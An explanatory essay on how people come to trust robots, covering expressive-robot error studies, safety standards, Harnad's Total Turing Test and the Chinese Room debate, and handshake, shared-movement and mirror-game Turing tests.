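A human-like manner may make a robot's mistakes more damaging. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh", while the other half met one that said the same things but kept still. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, all the participants were men, each session took about two and a half hours, and a hidden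 operator ran the robot from a script.

Each man talked with Pepper for four minutes about a topic such as travel or music. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose one of three items to help him survive, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's opinion. Each man went through this sequence three times. Pepper behaved sensibly the first two times, but the third time it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

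Because of the errors, the men changed their choices to match Pepper's advice less than half as often. Reported trust fell sharply for both versions. Activity rose in frontal brain areas that people use to reason about other minds when the expressive Pepper made the errors, but not when the motionless one did. The researchers conclude that people treated the expressive robot's errors as a breach of social rules and the motionless robot's as a technical glitch.

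The researchers also measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, in the men's saliva. It went up when the robot made errors. Among men who had the expressive robot, those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers therefore think oxytocin was a sign of wariness here.

How much more trust the expressive robot lost is less clear than the press release suggests. The paper says expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their own article for the public, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*. They say errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that what expressiveness changed was how people's brains handled the errors. The link from brain activity through oxytocin to lower trust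 comes from exploratory analyses.

The errors also came last in the main experiment, after the men had been talking to a robot for a long time, so fatigue or boredom could explain some of the changes. They do not easily explain the differences between the two Peppers, however. Further analyses that varied the order gave small effects in the same direction. Topoglu (2026), in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, reports that people who met the faulty robot first felt more rapport with it once it worked properly. People may therefore still build rapport with a robot after a bad start, at least in conversation.

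The men were probably also right to become wary, because a robot that argues illogically deserves less influence. They would be trusting it too little if they kept ignoring it after someone had fixed it. People do make this mistake with software. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

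Hidden operators ran the robots in the fire, dormitory and Pepper studies, which let researchers produce failures on cue. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers rarely study how trust forms with fully autonomous robots. Real failures are often less clear-cut. A robot may leave a task half done, or make a mistake that nobody notices until later.

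### Helping people judge a robot

One remedy is for the robot to show how confident it is. In 2013, Munjal Desai and colleagues had people share control with a robot that could drive itself but sometimes became unreliable. When people could see the robot's confidence, they took control at different times, but they didn't say they trusted it any more or less. The change in behaviour matters more for safety, provided people take over at the right moments.

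Better evidence of a benefit comes from aviation. In a study John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006, pilots in a flight simulator used a system that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates of the system's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Similarly, a warning about each wet glass would help the owner of the glass-carrying robot more than knowing that the robot succeeds 93% of the time. But the robot's confidence has to be accurate. If it doesn't detect that a glass is wet, it will display high confidence and then drop the glass.

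Robots could also signal when something has gone wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the Georgia Tech researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". A warning beforehand may not be enough, since volunteers followed the guide robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. They questioned it only when it made an obvious error during the emergency.

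Timing matters for repairing trust too. The Georgia Tech team tested this with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. After making a mistake, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people an additional reason to trust it. Each approach worked when the robot used it while asking people to follow it again, but not immediately after the mistake.

What a robot says after a mistake also affects how people judge it. In an experiment described in *Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, 326 people judged a guide robot that had made an error. They thought it more capable if it identified the mistake and said how it would put things right, but they liked it more, and were more willing to use it, if it simply apologised. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* reports that, in a study using an interactive storyboard, people lost more trust in a domestic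 robot when it made bigger errors.

In a simulated emergency, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that explanations can persuade people to follow a robot when everyone else is going the other way (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). That would save lives if the crowd was heading for a blocked exit, but people would die if the robot was leading them to one. The same applies to apologies and promises, because engineers can program a robot to apologise without fixing its fault, and people who then trust it again will be worse off. Trials of explanations, apologies or promises should therefore include some robots that are still faulty and check that people refuse to rely on them.

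A robot can also give signals with its body. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot that watches for people nearby. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the robot may stop, move out of the way or drop to its knees, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. Kneeling has a practical purpose because a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, whereas stopping the motors is usually enough to make a robot arm on a bench safe.

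Tangermann writes that Digit 5 "cowers in apparent fear", attributing a mind to the robot as people do to moving triangles. A worker can learn from the kneeling that the robot has detected them without believing that it is afraid. Agility has not published any measurement of how the kneeling affects trust, which it could raise or lower. After seeing the robot kneel a few hundred times, workers may start to walk in front of it without looking, which would make it more dangerous when its sensors miss someone.

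### What safety rules ask for

Safety rules for robots have traditionally dealt with the machine more than with what people believe about it. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), has rules on such things as how fast a robot may move near people, how hard it may press against them and when it must stop. These rules protect a worker who trusts the robot too much as well as one who doesn't. The standard also requires manufacturers to tell users about the robot's limits and remaining risks.

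Other guidance addresses trust more directly. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, treats deception and unnecessary anthropomorphism as hazards that designers should reduce. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that their overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires something close to legibility. Where relevant, machines with some autonomy must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand. The regulation does not set a test for whether operators then rely on the machine the right amount.

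## Arguments for testing the body as well as the words

Two years before he described the typed game, Turing considered building an entire artificial person. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery such as television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, which he thought would put ordinary citizens in serious danger.

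Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he set it aside as too slow and impracticable. With the technology of 1948, the machine would have been immense, even if a stationary brain controlled its body from a distance. It would also have had no contact with food, sex or sport. He proposed starting instead with a brain that had little or no body, and trying it on games, languages, translation, codes and mathematics. He wrote that learning a language would be the most impressive of these because it was the most human, but he suspected that it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible.

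Turing originally left out the body because it was hard to build, not because he thought it was irrelevant to thinking. He was too pessimistic about language, since language models have learned to converse from text alone. Philosophers still disagree about whether a machine that learns this way knows what its words mean, and much of the case for physical tests depends on the answer.

### Harnad's argument

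The best-known case for bringing the body back comes from Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, where he proposed the Total Turing Test. It rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can observe another person's mind, so we judge whether others have minds by what they do.
2. People do much more than exchange written messages. They also recognise, handle and describe real things.
3. A computer could in principle hold a perfect written conversation by manipulating symbols it does not understand.
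4. Words get their meaning from contact with the things they refer to, either directly or through other words learned that way.

If all four are right, conversation is too weak a test of a mind, and a machine should also have to deal with the physical world as people do.

You feel your own pain, but you know that your neighbour is in pain only because she winces or tells you. Harnad thinks we all give each other an informal Turing test in this way, and that it would be arbitrary to hold a robot to a stricter standard than a neighbour.

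People also do a lot besides talk. Harnad compares testing only part of what people do to looking for laws of motion that apply only to some objects, where many wrong laws would fit. There are many ways to build a machine that only plays chess, and most of them tell us little about how people think. The more a machine has to do, the fewer designs will work. This is reasonable, but it supports testing more abilities of any kind, not just physical ones, and a longer and harder conversation would also rule out some designs.

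The premise about symbols comes from the philosopher John Searle, who described a thought experiment called the Chinese Room in 1980. In it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the shapes and passes back the ones the rules tell him to. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules would do nothing more than he does, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

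Critics replied that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book and the room, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still know no Chinese. The memorised rules could still create a second mind in his head without his knowing. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), Harnad accepts that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched.

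Harnad argues that the thought experiment avoids the usual problem of other minds. Normally, you can't become a machine to find out whether it has a mind. But if having a mind depends only on running the right program, on any hardware, then a person can run the program and report whether they understand anything.

That report may be less reliable than it seems. Hauser (1993) points out in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that nobody could follow the rules fast enough to keep up a conversation, and that we can hardly imagine what doing so would be like. Someone who conversed fluently this way might well feel that they understood the language.

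According to Harnad, Searle has no way to connect the shapes in the room to the world. He compares this to learning a language from a dictionary alone. Looking up a Chinese word in a Chinese dictionary leads only to more Chinese words, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. His solution is that people learn some words by seeing and handling things, then use those words to learn others. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is without seeing one.

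### From toys to physical copies

Harnad later placed the Total Turing Test in a hierarchy, where it is level T3.

| Level | What the machine must match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Some part of what people can do, such as playing chess | Every other ability |
| T2 | Everything people can do in writing | Every physical ability |
| T3 | Everything people can do in words and in the physical world | Its insides |
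| T4 | All of that, plus how the body and brain work inside | What it is made of |
| T5 | A human being, down to the molecules | Nothing anyone could measure |

The small "t" stands for "toy". Harnad does not count toys as Turing tests, because a judge can easily tell a toy from a person by asking it to do something else.

He also requires a machine to keep up its performance for a lifetime, and says that fooling 70% of people once is scientifically meaningless. By this standard, GPT-4.5 won Turing's party game in San Diego but did not pass T2.

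T3 includes facial expressions and arguably even blushing, but it does not require a machine to look human. Harnad thinks looking nonhuman is not evidence against having a mind, since other animals have minds and aliens might too.

Harnad explains why he stops at T3 by asking you to imagine learning today that nine friends you have known for 40 years are all man-made, three of them at T3, three at T4 and three at T5. He argues that you couldn't safely deprive any of them of their civil rights, because you never had any reason to doubt them, and you don't scan your other friends' brains before treating them as people. Most readers will probably agree, but the example supports stopping at T3 less strongly than he wants. You might refuse to take away a friend's rights because you could be wrong, while still thinking that the friends with human brains are more likely to have feelings.

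### Searle inside the robot

Searle had already considered giving the computer a body, as Schweizer (2012) describes in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*. Searle imagines himself inside a robot where, without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its cameras and some of those he sends out move its arms. When the robot sees a hamburger and reaches for it, he is still only matching shapes, so he concludes that the body adds no understanding.

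Harnad answers by asking whether the robot can see. For the thought experiment to work, Searle has to do everything the robot does without seeing anything. If he receives only the cameras' output, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so it is no surprise that he doesn't see. If he does the cameras' job himself by looking at the hamburger, he sees it. A person can run a computer's program, but can't do a camera's work without some kind of light sensor.

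Hauser thinks there is a third possibility, that Searle could do the cameras' work of turning light into signals without consciously seeing. This would resemble blindsight, in which some people with brain damage respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. Hauser argues that if unconscious seeing is real seeing, then Searle in the original room might understand unconsciously. If it isn't, the robot is as vulnerable to Searle's argument as the computer was.

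Harnad's answer is also too broad. It works for a chatbot connected to a webcam, because Searle can't replace the webcam with rules either, but few people would think the webcam gave the chatbot understanding. Harnad agrees, and thinks sensing has to shape how a machine handles symbols throughout, unlike the light sensor on an automatic door. The argument about Searle's eyes doesn't establish this, though it may be true.

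Daniel Dennett's reply to Searle is more convincing. He said we should ask whether the whole robot understands, not whether Searle, the man inside it, does. Schweizer illustrates this with a robot that hears an instruction in Chinese to raise its right hand and hop on its left foot. The robot obeys, but Searle could not have, because he doesn't know what the words mean. If the robot can do something that Searle can't, his ignorance is poor evidence about what the robot understands. As Schweizer says, this defeats Searle's counterexample without proving that the robot understands.

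### What language models change

In 1991, Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever encountering any. He suspected that only a machine with human physical abilities could pass even the written test. Language models make his suspicion look wrong, at least for conversations of up to 100 minutes, the longest in the Finnish experiment.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that nobody can honestly claim to have expected what ChatGPT can do. He still denies that it understands anything. He suggests that regularities in language, which emerge only in enormous amounts of text, help to make up for ChatGPT's lack of contact with the world.

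Others disagree about how serious that lack is. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because human writers had already connected the words to the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues instead that models trained only on text may have the relevant kind of grounding, and that adding images to the training does not guarantee it.

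*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes a more basic objection from the philosopher William Rapaport. A robot with a camera connects the word "cat" to an image of a cat inside its own system, not to the cat itself. Grounding therefore leaves the robot inside the circle of symbols; "at best, it widens the circle". This seems right, but it is also true of people, whose brains receive only nerve signals. A body does give a robot a way to correct its mistakes. A robot with the wrong idea of "full" will spill the coffee, whereas a chatbot with the same wrong idea may never get any sign of the error.

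Harnad doubts that engineers can ground a language model's words by adding a body to it. In 2024 the robot maker Figure released a video of a humanoid that used an OpenAI model to talk while it handed a man an apple. In blog posts collected under *Propositionality*, Harnad called it a toy and said its words were still ungrounded. He thinks a robot must first learn about things directly, as a two-year-old does, and only then learn from a language model as if from a tutor. But this is a prediction about engineering and not part of his test, so a robot built around a language model would pass T3 if it could do everything people can do for a lifetime.

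### Whether typed questions can reveal a body

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that the Total Turing Test was unnecessary, because typed questions can already expose a machine that has not lived in a human body. One of his questions asks what holding a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like:

- having a cup of cold water poured on your head
- having someone slap your backside
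- having your foot wake up after being asleep
- having a mouthful of cold soup

Everyone French asked chose the foot. None of them had considered the question before, but they could remember both sensations. He doubted that a computer with no mouth or feet could answer such questions consistently.

A machine that guessed would be right a quarter of the time, so French wanted a long list of questions. His interrogator would first put them to a large sample of people, then ask both players and pick as the human the one whose answers were closer to the sample's. He admitted that this method would also fail people from other cultures and people with disabilities. He thought the Turing test tested human life more than intelligence, and was far too hard to be useful.

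The Coca-Cola question is no longer a fair test, because French published it with the answer and a model may have read both. A new question of the same kind would probably be only slightly better, because people often describe fizzy drinks and feet waking from numbness with the same words, such as "prickly" and "tingling", and a model can match those descriptions without having felt either.

*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) showed how this could work long before modern chatbots. French had said that "Flugly" would be an awful name for a glamorous actress, a good one for an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy and a perfect one for a teddy bear. Turney used a search engine to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear" on relevant web pages, then converted the results to ratings out of 10.

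| Name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |

The order matches French's, but this is weak evidence on its own. A random order would match one time in six, the two lower ratings depend on just five pages, and the method always gives the lowest item a 1 and the highest a 10. But Turney only counted words, and language models pick up much subtler patterns.

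Some of French's questions are small experiments. In one, he asks the players to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers and try to move the others. People can't separate their ring fingers. This is a familiar party trick, so a model's training text may include the answer. He also suggests flashing letters where a person's blind spot would be. This is harder to fake, but it is already close to a physical test of the eye.

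Questions about bodily experience did little to expose the models in San Diego or Finland. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) gives an example from San Diego, "what does warmth feel like?" In Finland, 14 of the 36 judges each looked once for signs of a body or physical surroundings, and Segersven and Henttonen found that these judges tended to be less confident in their final verdicts.

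None of these judges used French's full method, with its long list and its sample of human answers, and that method might still expose a model. But French rejected a harder test mainly because hardly any machine could pass the easy one, which is no longer true.

### Whether behaviour is evidence of a mind

Hauser accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind but objects that Harnad can't, given his own view, because Harnad wrote in 1991 that there is "no evidence for me that anyone else but me has a mind". Hauser asks how the Total Turing Test can be better evidence than the written one if no behaviour is evidence.

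Harnad replied that T3 gives engineers more to reproduce and judges more chances to spot a failure. Passing would leave open whether the machine had a mind, but failing could count as evidence that it didn't.

If failing the test is evidence that a robot has no mind, passing it must be evidence that it has one. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a robot has a mind and a 50% chance that it will fail the test. If failing would lower your estimate to 20%, passing must raise it to 80%, because the two have to average out to the 50% you started with. So Hauser is right about the inconsistency, but Harnad could fix it by dropping his claim that there is no evidence, and that would strengthen his test.

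Hauser also objected that if a machine needs physical abilities to converse like a person, a written test will detect them indirectly, so a physical test is unnecessary. If it doesn't need them, he argued, failing a physical test is not evidence about its grasp of language. Language models now suggest that it doesn't need them. Harnad answered that a program that passed T2 without any grounding would have no mind, citing Searle's Chinese Room argument. On Harnad's view, the models' success therefore makes T3 more important, but only if Searle is right. Someone who just wants to know what a robot can do has a simpler reason to test its body, because conversation doesn't show what the robot can do physically.

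Hauser also thinks Harnad sets the standard much too high. People don't check that a dog can do everything a human can before they say it wants to go out. If having a mind required passing the Total Turing Test, every dog and many people who are blind or paralysed would be excluded. Harnad responded that scientists should model the normal case first. Hauser doubts that a normal case exists, since no single person can do most of the things people can do.

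He prefers partial tests, each of which is evidence for a particular ability. The physical tests that researchers have run fit this approach because they cover things like a handshake or a minute of gestures. Harnad would call these tests toys, but they can still be good evidence about those abilities.

### Testing a whole kind of machine

In *The Truly Total Turing Test*, Schweizer (1998) argues that Harnad's test is too easy because it checks only whether a single robot can fit into a world where people have already created languages and customs. Schweizer would test a whole kind of machine, to see whether a community of them could create its own language and culture.

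Schweizer bases this partly on a theory of meaning from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Most people can talk about gold without being able to tell it from similar-looking minerals, because they belong to a community that includes experts who can. What they mean depends on their contact with the world and with other speakers, as well as on what is in their heads. Schweizer therefore doubts that a newly built robot with English already installed means water when it says "water", though it might after years of washing dishes and talking to people.

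Even then, he says, the robot would be borrowing a language that robots may have been unable to create. He compares it to a chess program that beats everyone, although machines of its kind never invented a game. To pass his test, the robots would have to start with what humans had before language.

Humans can do something like this. After Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils developed a sign language of their own. But the test would be very hard to run on robots. It could take generations, and it would disqualify any robot that had learned from human text. It is also a strange way to judge an individual, since we accept that a person understands English without asking whether she could have helped to invent it. We could learn a lot from Schweizer's test about where a machine's intelligence came from, but very little about whether a kitchen robot knows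 what "hot" means.

### How the tests compare

A physical test can be useful without settling any of these arguments about minds. Charles Ortiz, Anthony Zador and Jim Fan, for example, have each proposed tests that focus on physical skill. A robot handing you a package might let go too early, grip too hard, lose its balance as the weight shifts, or drop the package and carry on as if it hadn't.

What the designer hides determines which of these failures a judge can detect. A judge who feels a robot's grip through a handle can't tell whether the robot is about to fall over. If the judge sees only a tidy kitchen, they can't tell whether the robot took ten minutes or all night, or how many times it fell, unless a fall broke something. The table describes a typical version of each test.

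| Test | What the judge has to go on | What is hidden | What the machine is compared with | What counts as a pass | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Turing test | Typed replies | Bodies, voices and actions | A person typing | Judges can't reliably pick out the machine | Badly timed replies, but no physical failures |
| Total Turing Test | Everything the machine says and does, for a lifetime | Its insides; its looks don't count | People in general | Nobody can tell its abilities from a person's | Timing, force, balance and recovery |
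| Touch | Force and movement felt through a hand or handle | The rest of the body | A person making the same movement | It feels as human as the person does | Timing and force; recovery if the judge disturbs the movement |
| Watching movement | The movement of a plain figure | Face, skin and metal | Recordings of people | Judges rate it as human as the people | Timing and balance; recovery if the recording includes a mistake |
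| Person or program | The live behaviour of a robot or character | Whether anyone is controlling it | A person controlling the same body | Judges think a person is in control | Timing and recovery; force and balance if it has a physical body |
| Finished work | A tidy room or a cooked meal | The worker and the whole process | Work done by a person | Judges can't tell who did it | Damage from too much force, and mistakes left uncorrected |

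## Tests by touch and shared movement

In a handshake, both people move at once, and each can feel how the other responds. Around 2010, Amir Karniel, Ilana Nisky, Guy Avraham and colleagues in Israel built a Physical Turing test around this. The judge shakes hands through a stylus, a pen-like handle attached to a small motorised arm, moving it up and down while the motor pushes back. A second person holds a similar stylus. In some handshakes, the force on the judge's hand comes from that person's movements. In others, it comes from a computer model that either responds to the judge's movements or shakes by itself. After every two handshakes, the judge says which felt more human.

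Like Turing's teleprinter, the styluses hide what the other party looks and feels like, so that only the movement counts.

### Three ways to grade a handshake

*Three Alternatives to measure the human-likeness of a handshake model* (Nisky, Avraham and Karniel, 2012) compares three versions of the handshake test. Each version grades a model between 0 and 1, with higher grades for more human handshakes. Nautilus also published the full paper as *Man or Machine?*.

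In the pure version, the judge always compares a model with a person:

pure grade = 2 × (share of trials in which the judge picks the model)

A model's score is twice the share of trials in which the judge picks it as the human, so a model picked in 3 trials out of 10 gets 0.6. A judge who can't tell the model from the human should pick the model half the time, which gives 1. Scores are capped at 1, on the grounds that a model can't be more human than a human. Without the cap, GPT-4.5, which interrogators in San Diego picked 73% of the time, would have scored 1.46.

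The pure version is little use for comparing bad models. If the judge recognises the person every time, every model scores 0, even if some feel much less mechanical than others. The other two versions solve this by degrading the human handshake.

In the noise version, the judge compares a model with a human handshake that has some artificial shaking mixed in, a little faster than people normally shake hands. With no noise, she nearly always picks the human. With a lot of noise, even a crude model may feel more human. A graph of her choices usually forms an S shape, known as a psychometric curve. This sketch uses invented numbers:

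```
Judge picks
the model
 100% |                                         *
      |                                 *
      |
  50% | - - - - - - - - - - - - *
      |                         |
      |                 *       |
   0% | *       *               |
      +-+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+-
        0      0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8      1
          Share of noise in the human handshake
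```

The curve crosses 50% at 0.6. This is the point of subjective equality, where the two handshakes feel equally human to the judge. The grade follows from it:

noise grade = 1 − point of subjective equality

The model in the sketch gets a grade of 0.4. A perfect model would feel as human as a handshake with no noise, so its point of subjective equality would be 0 and its grade would be 1.

In the weighted version, both handshakes are blends. One is always half human and half a reference model. The other blends the human with the model under test, in proportions that change from trial to trial. The horizontal axis of the curve now shows the human share of the second blend minus the human share of the first, which is always 0.5:

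weighted grade = 0.5 − point of subjective equality

Suppose the second blend feels as human as the first when it is only 20% human. The point of subjective equality is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the model scores 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. A worse model might need a blend that is 70% human, which puts the point of subjective equality at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the score at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A model exactly as good as the reference scores 0.5.

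The three grades are therefore not interchangeable. A score of 0.5 in the pure version means the judge picked the model a quarter of the time, but in the weighted version it means only that the model matched the reference, which could itself be terrible. A model might also feel human on its own but odd when blended with a real handshake, and Nisky and colleagues say the weighted version is unsuitable for such models.

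### What felt human

The first demonstration compared two models, each made of a virtual spring and a virtual damper. The spring pushes back harder the farther the judge moves the stylus, and the damper resists more the faster she moves it. One model had a spring stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, and the other had a stiffness of 20 and a lighter damper. If the judge moved the stylus 5 cm, the first spring would push back with 2.5 newtons, about the weight of 250 grams, and the second with 1 newton. The softer model felt more human in all three versions, but the published results came from a single judge.

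For the 2012 comparison, Nisky and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers in pairs, with five pairs for each version of the test. Each judge interacted with each model 80 times. One model was a spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre and no damper, and another was the softer spring and damper from the demonstration. The third did not respond to the judge's movements and produced a mixture of waves at about two shakes per second.

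In the pure version, judges almost always recognised the human, so all three models scored close to 0. The other two versions separated the models. The bare spring ranked last in both, but the waves ranked first in the weighted version and the spring-and-damper model ranked first in the noise version.

Nisky and colleagues suggest that people look for different things in a handshake. A spring and damper only responds, which may feel natural to someone who likes to lead. The waves start moving on their own, which may suit someone who usually follows. This is plausible, but nobody measured whether the judges were leaders or followers. Each version also had a different group of only five judges, so the results may have differed simply because the judges did. The paper shows the curves of one judge from each version, and both ranked the top two models in the opposite order from their group.

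*Toward Perceiving Robots as Humans* (Avraham, Nisky and colleagues, 2012) used the noise version of the test to compare three later, more sophisticated models. One, called "tit-for-tat", imitated the judge's own handshake, another was based on a theory of how the nervous system controls muscles, and the third used machine learning. According to Ben-Gurion University, ten judges took part. The tit-for-tat and machine-learning models felt the most human. Imitation may work well here because a judge who shakes hands normally gets a fairly normal handshake back, though it would presumably work less well if the judge did something strange as a test.

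### The rest of the hand

A stylus that moves only up and down leaves out most of a real handshake. The judge feels no skin, warmth, moisture or grip. She doesn't see the hand approach or have to decide when to let go. A model could get a perfect score and still be no help to an engineer who needs a robot to find someone's hand and grip it without hurting the person.

When a test includes the robot's hand, people can often identify the robot by how the hand feels. Stock-Homburg, Peters and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Handshake Turing Test for anthropomorphic Robots*, asked 15 blindfolded people to feel a hand and say whether it belonged to a person or an android. The android's palms had heating pads, and both hands wore a white butler's glove and stayed still. Each participant felt each hand twice, in random order. They were right in 52 of 60 cases, and by the fourth touch all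 15 were right. They mistook the android's hand for a human one in 4 of 30 cases, and the human hand for the android's in another 4 of 30. Most described the android's hand as stiff, rubbery, small and unevenly warm.

If people can recognise a motionless robot hand through a glove, no improvement in its handshake will convince a judge that it is human. Stock-Homburg and colleagues therefore propose telling the judge that the hand is a robot's and asking whether a program or a remote human operator is moving it. They also propose a test without a judge, which would measure how closely the robot's path and grip force match those of two people shaking hands. That would be more repeatable, but someone would still have to find out which differences people notice.

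### A partner on the same handle

In other experiments, people and machines do a job together, so researchers can record how people act as well as what they believe. Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, used a crank with two handles. Two people who turn it together tend to fall into different roles. For example, one may do more of the speeding up and the other more of the slowing down. Reed and Peshkin then replaced one of the people with a hidden motor that pushed the way a human partner would.

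The participants thought they were working with a person. In an earlier report on this work, *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction* (2007), Reed, Patton and Peshkin said they had expected people to take on the role that complemented the motor's, as they would with a human. People didn't, and teams of a person and a motor also performed worse than teams of two people. The motor therefore passed a test based on what people say, but not one based on whether they work with it as they would with a person. Reed and colleagues concluded that human partners negotiate very subtly through the crank. The motor could not do this because it replayed a pattern of forces recorded from people.

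A machine that does respond to its partner has since done better. In the experiment that Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues (2020) describe in *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, 44 people bent their wrists back and forth to follow a moving target on a screen. A motorised handle connected each of them to a partner by a virtual spring:

turning force = stiffness × (partner's wrist angle − own wrist angle)

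The handle pulled the person forward when the partner was ahead and held them back when the partner was behind. With the stiffest spring, a 5-degree gap produced about 1.5 newton-metres of torque, which is easy to feel. With the softest, the same gap produced about a sixtieth of that, and people could not really tell that they had a partner.

The partner was either another participant behind a curtain, a fixed guide that followed the target perfectly and did not respond to the person, or a robot that inferred from the forces what the person was trying to do and adjusted its own movement. The researchers gave the robot about as much random error as the person had shown in a practice trial, so that it would not be too accurate to seem human.

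After each 30-second trial, participants rated their partner from −2 (robot) to +2 (human). They clearly identified the fixed guide as a robot, but their ratings of the robot partner and the human partners did not differ significantly. Ivanova and colleagues call the robot partner the first controller to pass a haptic (touch-based) Turing test in a task that requires continuous feedback.

The robot passed in the sense that judges could not tell which partner it was. But they rated both partners almost evenly between "robot" and "human", so they were unsure about both rather than convinced that the robot was human. Perhaps even a real person feels a bit robotic through a motorised handle, which would make the test easier for a machine to pass.

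Participants also noticed differences that didn't show up in their answers to the human-or-robot question. They found the robot partner more predictable and more helpful than a person. At the end, they ranked the fixed guide first, the robot partner second and the human last. The guide had an unfair advantage because it always had the target's exact location. The robot partner is a better comparison because the researchers had matched its skill to the participant's, and people still preferred it to a human. Someone designing a robot to help carry a table might reasonably decide not to make it push and pull like a person.

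### The mirror game

Two people can also coordinate without touching. In the mirror game, an exercise from theatre and dance therapy, one player moves and the other copies them as closely as possible, or both improvise together. In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a Turing test in virtual reality. Each player wore a headset and motion sensors and saw a standard avatar that showed the upper-body movements of a partner in another room. In half of the trials, neural networks controlled the avatar instead. The researchers had trained one network to follow and another to lead, using recordings of 48 people playing the game.

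Thirty-eight people each played 18 rounds of one or two minutes and decided after each round whether their partner was human. They judged correctly about 74% of the time.

| Judge's role | Took the program for a human | Took a human for the program | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 27% | 21% | 76% |
| Improvising | 25% | 26% | 75% |
| Leading | 30% | 29% | 70% |
| All rounds | 27% | 26% | 74% |

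Knorr and colleagues count this as a success and compare it to Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. That seems generous, because judges who guessed would be right 50% of the time, and these judges called the program human in 27% of its rounds but called real people human in 74% of theirs. The program's 27% is close to the 23% of games that ELIZA won in San Diego, although the tests are not strictly comparable because the San Diego judges had to choose between two players.

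Judges could recognize the program by several features of its movement. It moved more slowly than people did, and when it followed, its delay was longer and more regular. It also had trouble matching sudden changes in the judge's speed. Judges made fewer mistakes in rounds where the two players' accelerations differed more, which suggests that they used acceleration as a cue. Other researchers have built a test on timing alone, using the reaction times of the iCub robot.

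Waving also gave the program away. A person who sees someone start to wave recognises the gesture and joins in, soon moving in time with them. The program could not recognise a wave, so it copied each swing with the same delay. When the program led, it mostly played back a pre-generated sequence, and participants complained that they could see no intention in its movements. People did see intentions in the cardboard triangles and disc of Heider and Simmel's film, perhaps because the shapes reacted to one another, whereas the program, when leading, hardly reacted to the person in front of it.

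Few judges could explain how they decided. Most said that something felt "not right". Their accuracy varied a lot, with two judges getting every round right and six getting most of them wrong.

People liked their partner more when they thought it was human, whether or not it was. Believing that they were playing with a person may have made them warmer towards it, or they may have enjoyed the round first and then concluded that their partner was human. They gave both answers after the round ended, so the experiment can't show which came first.

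### Watching and taking part

Unlike a spectator, a judge who takes part can feel forces and try something unexpected to see what happens. *Observation vs. interaction in the recognition of human-like movements* (Mignone, Parziale and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of watching and touching. Nine people drew simple shapes on a tablet, and the researchers made two artificial versions of each drawing that followed the same path. One moved at constant speed, and the other changed speed with the curve of the line, as people's hands do.

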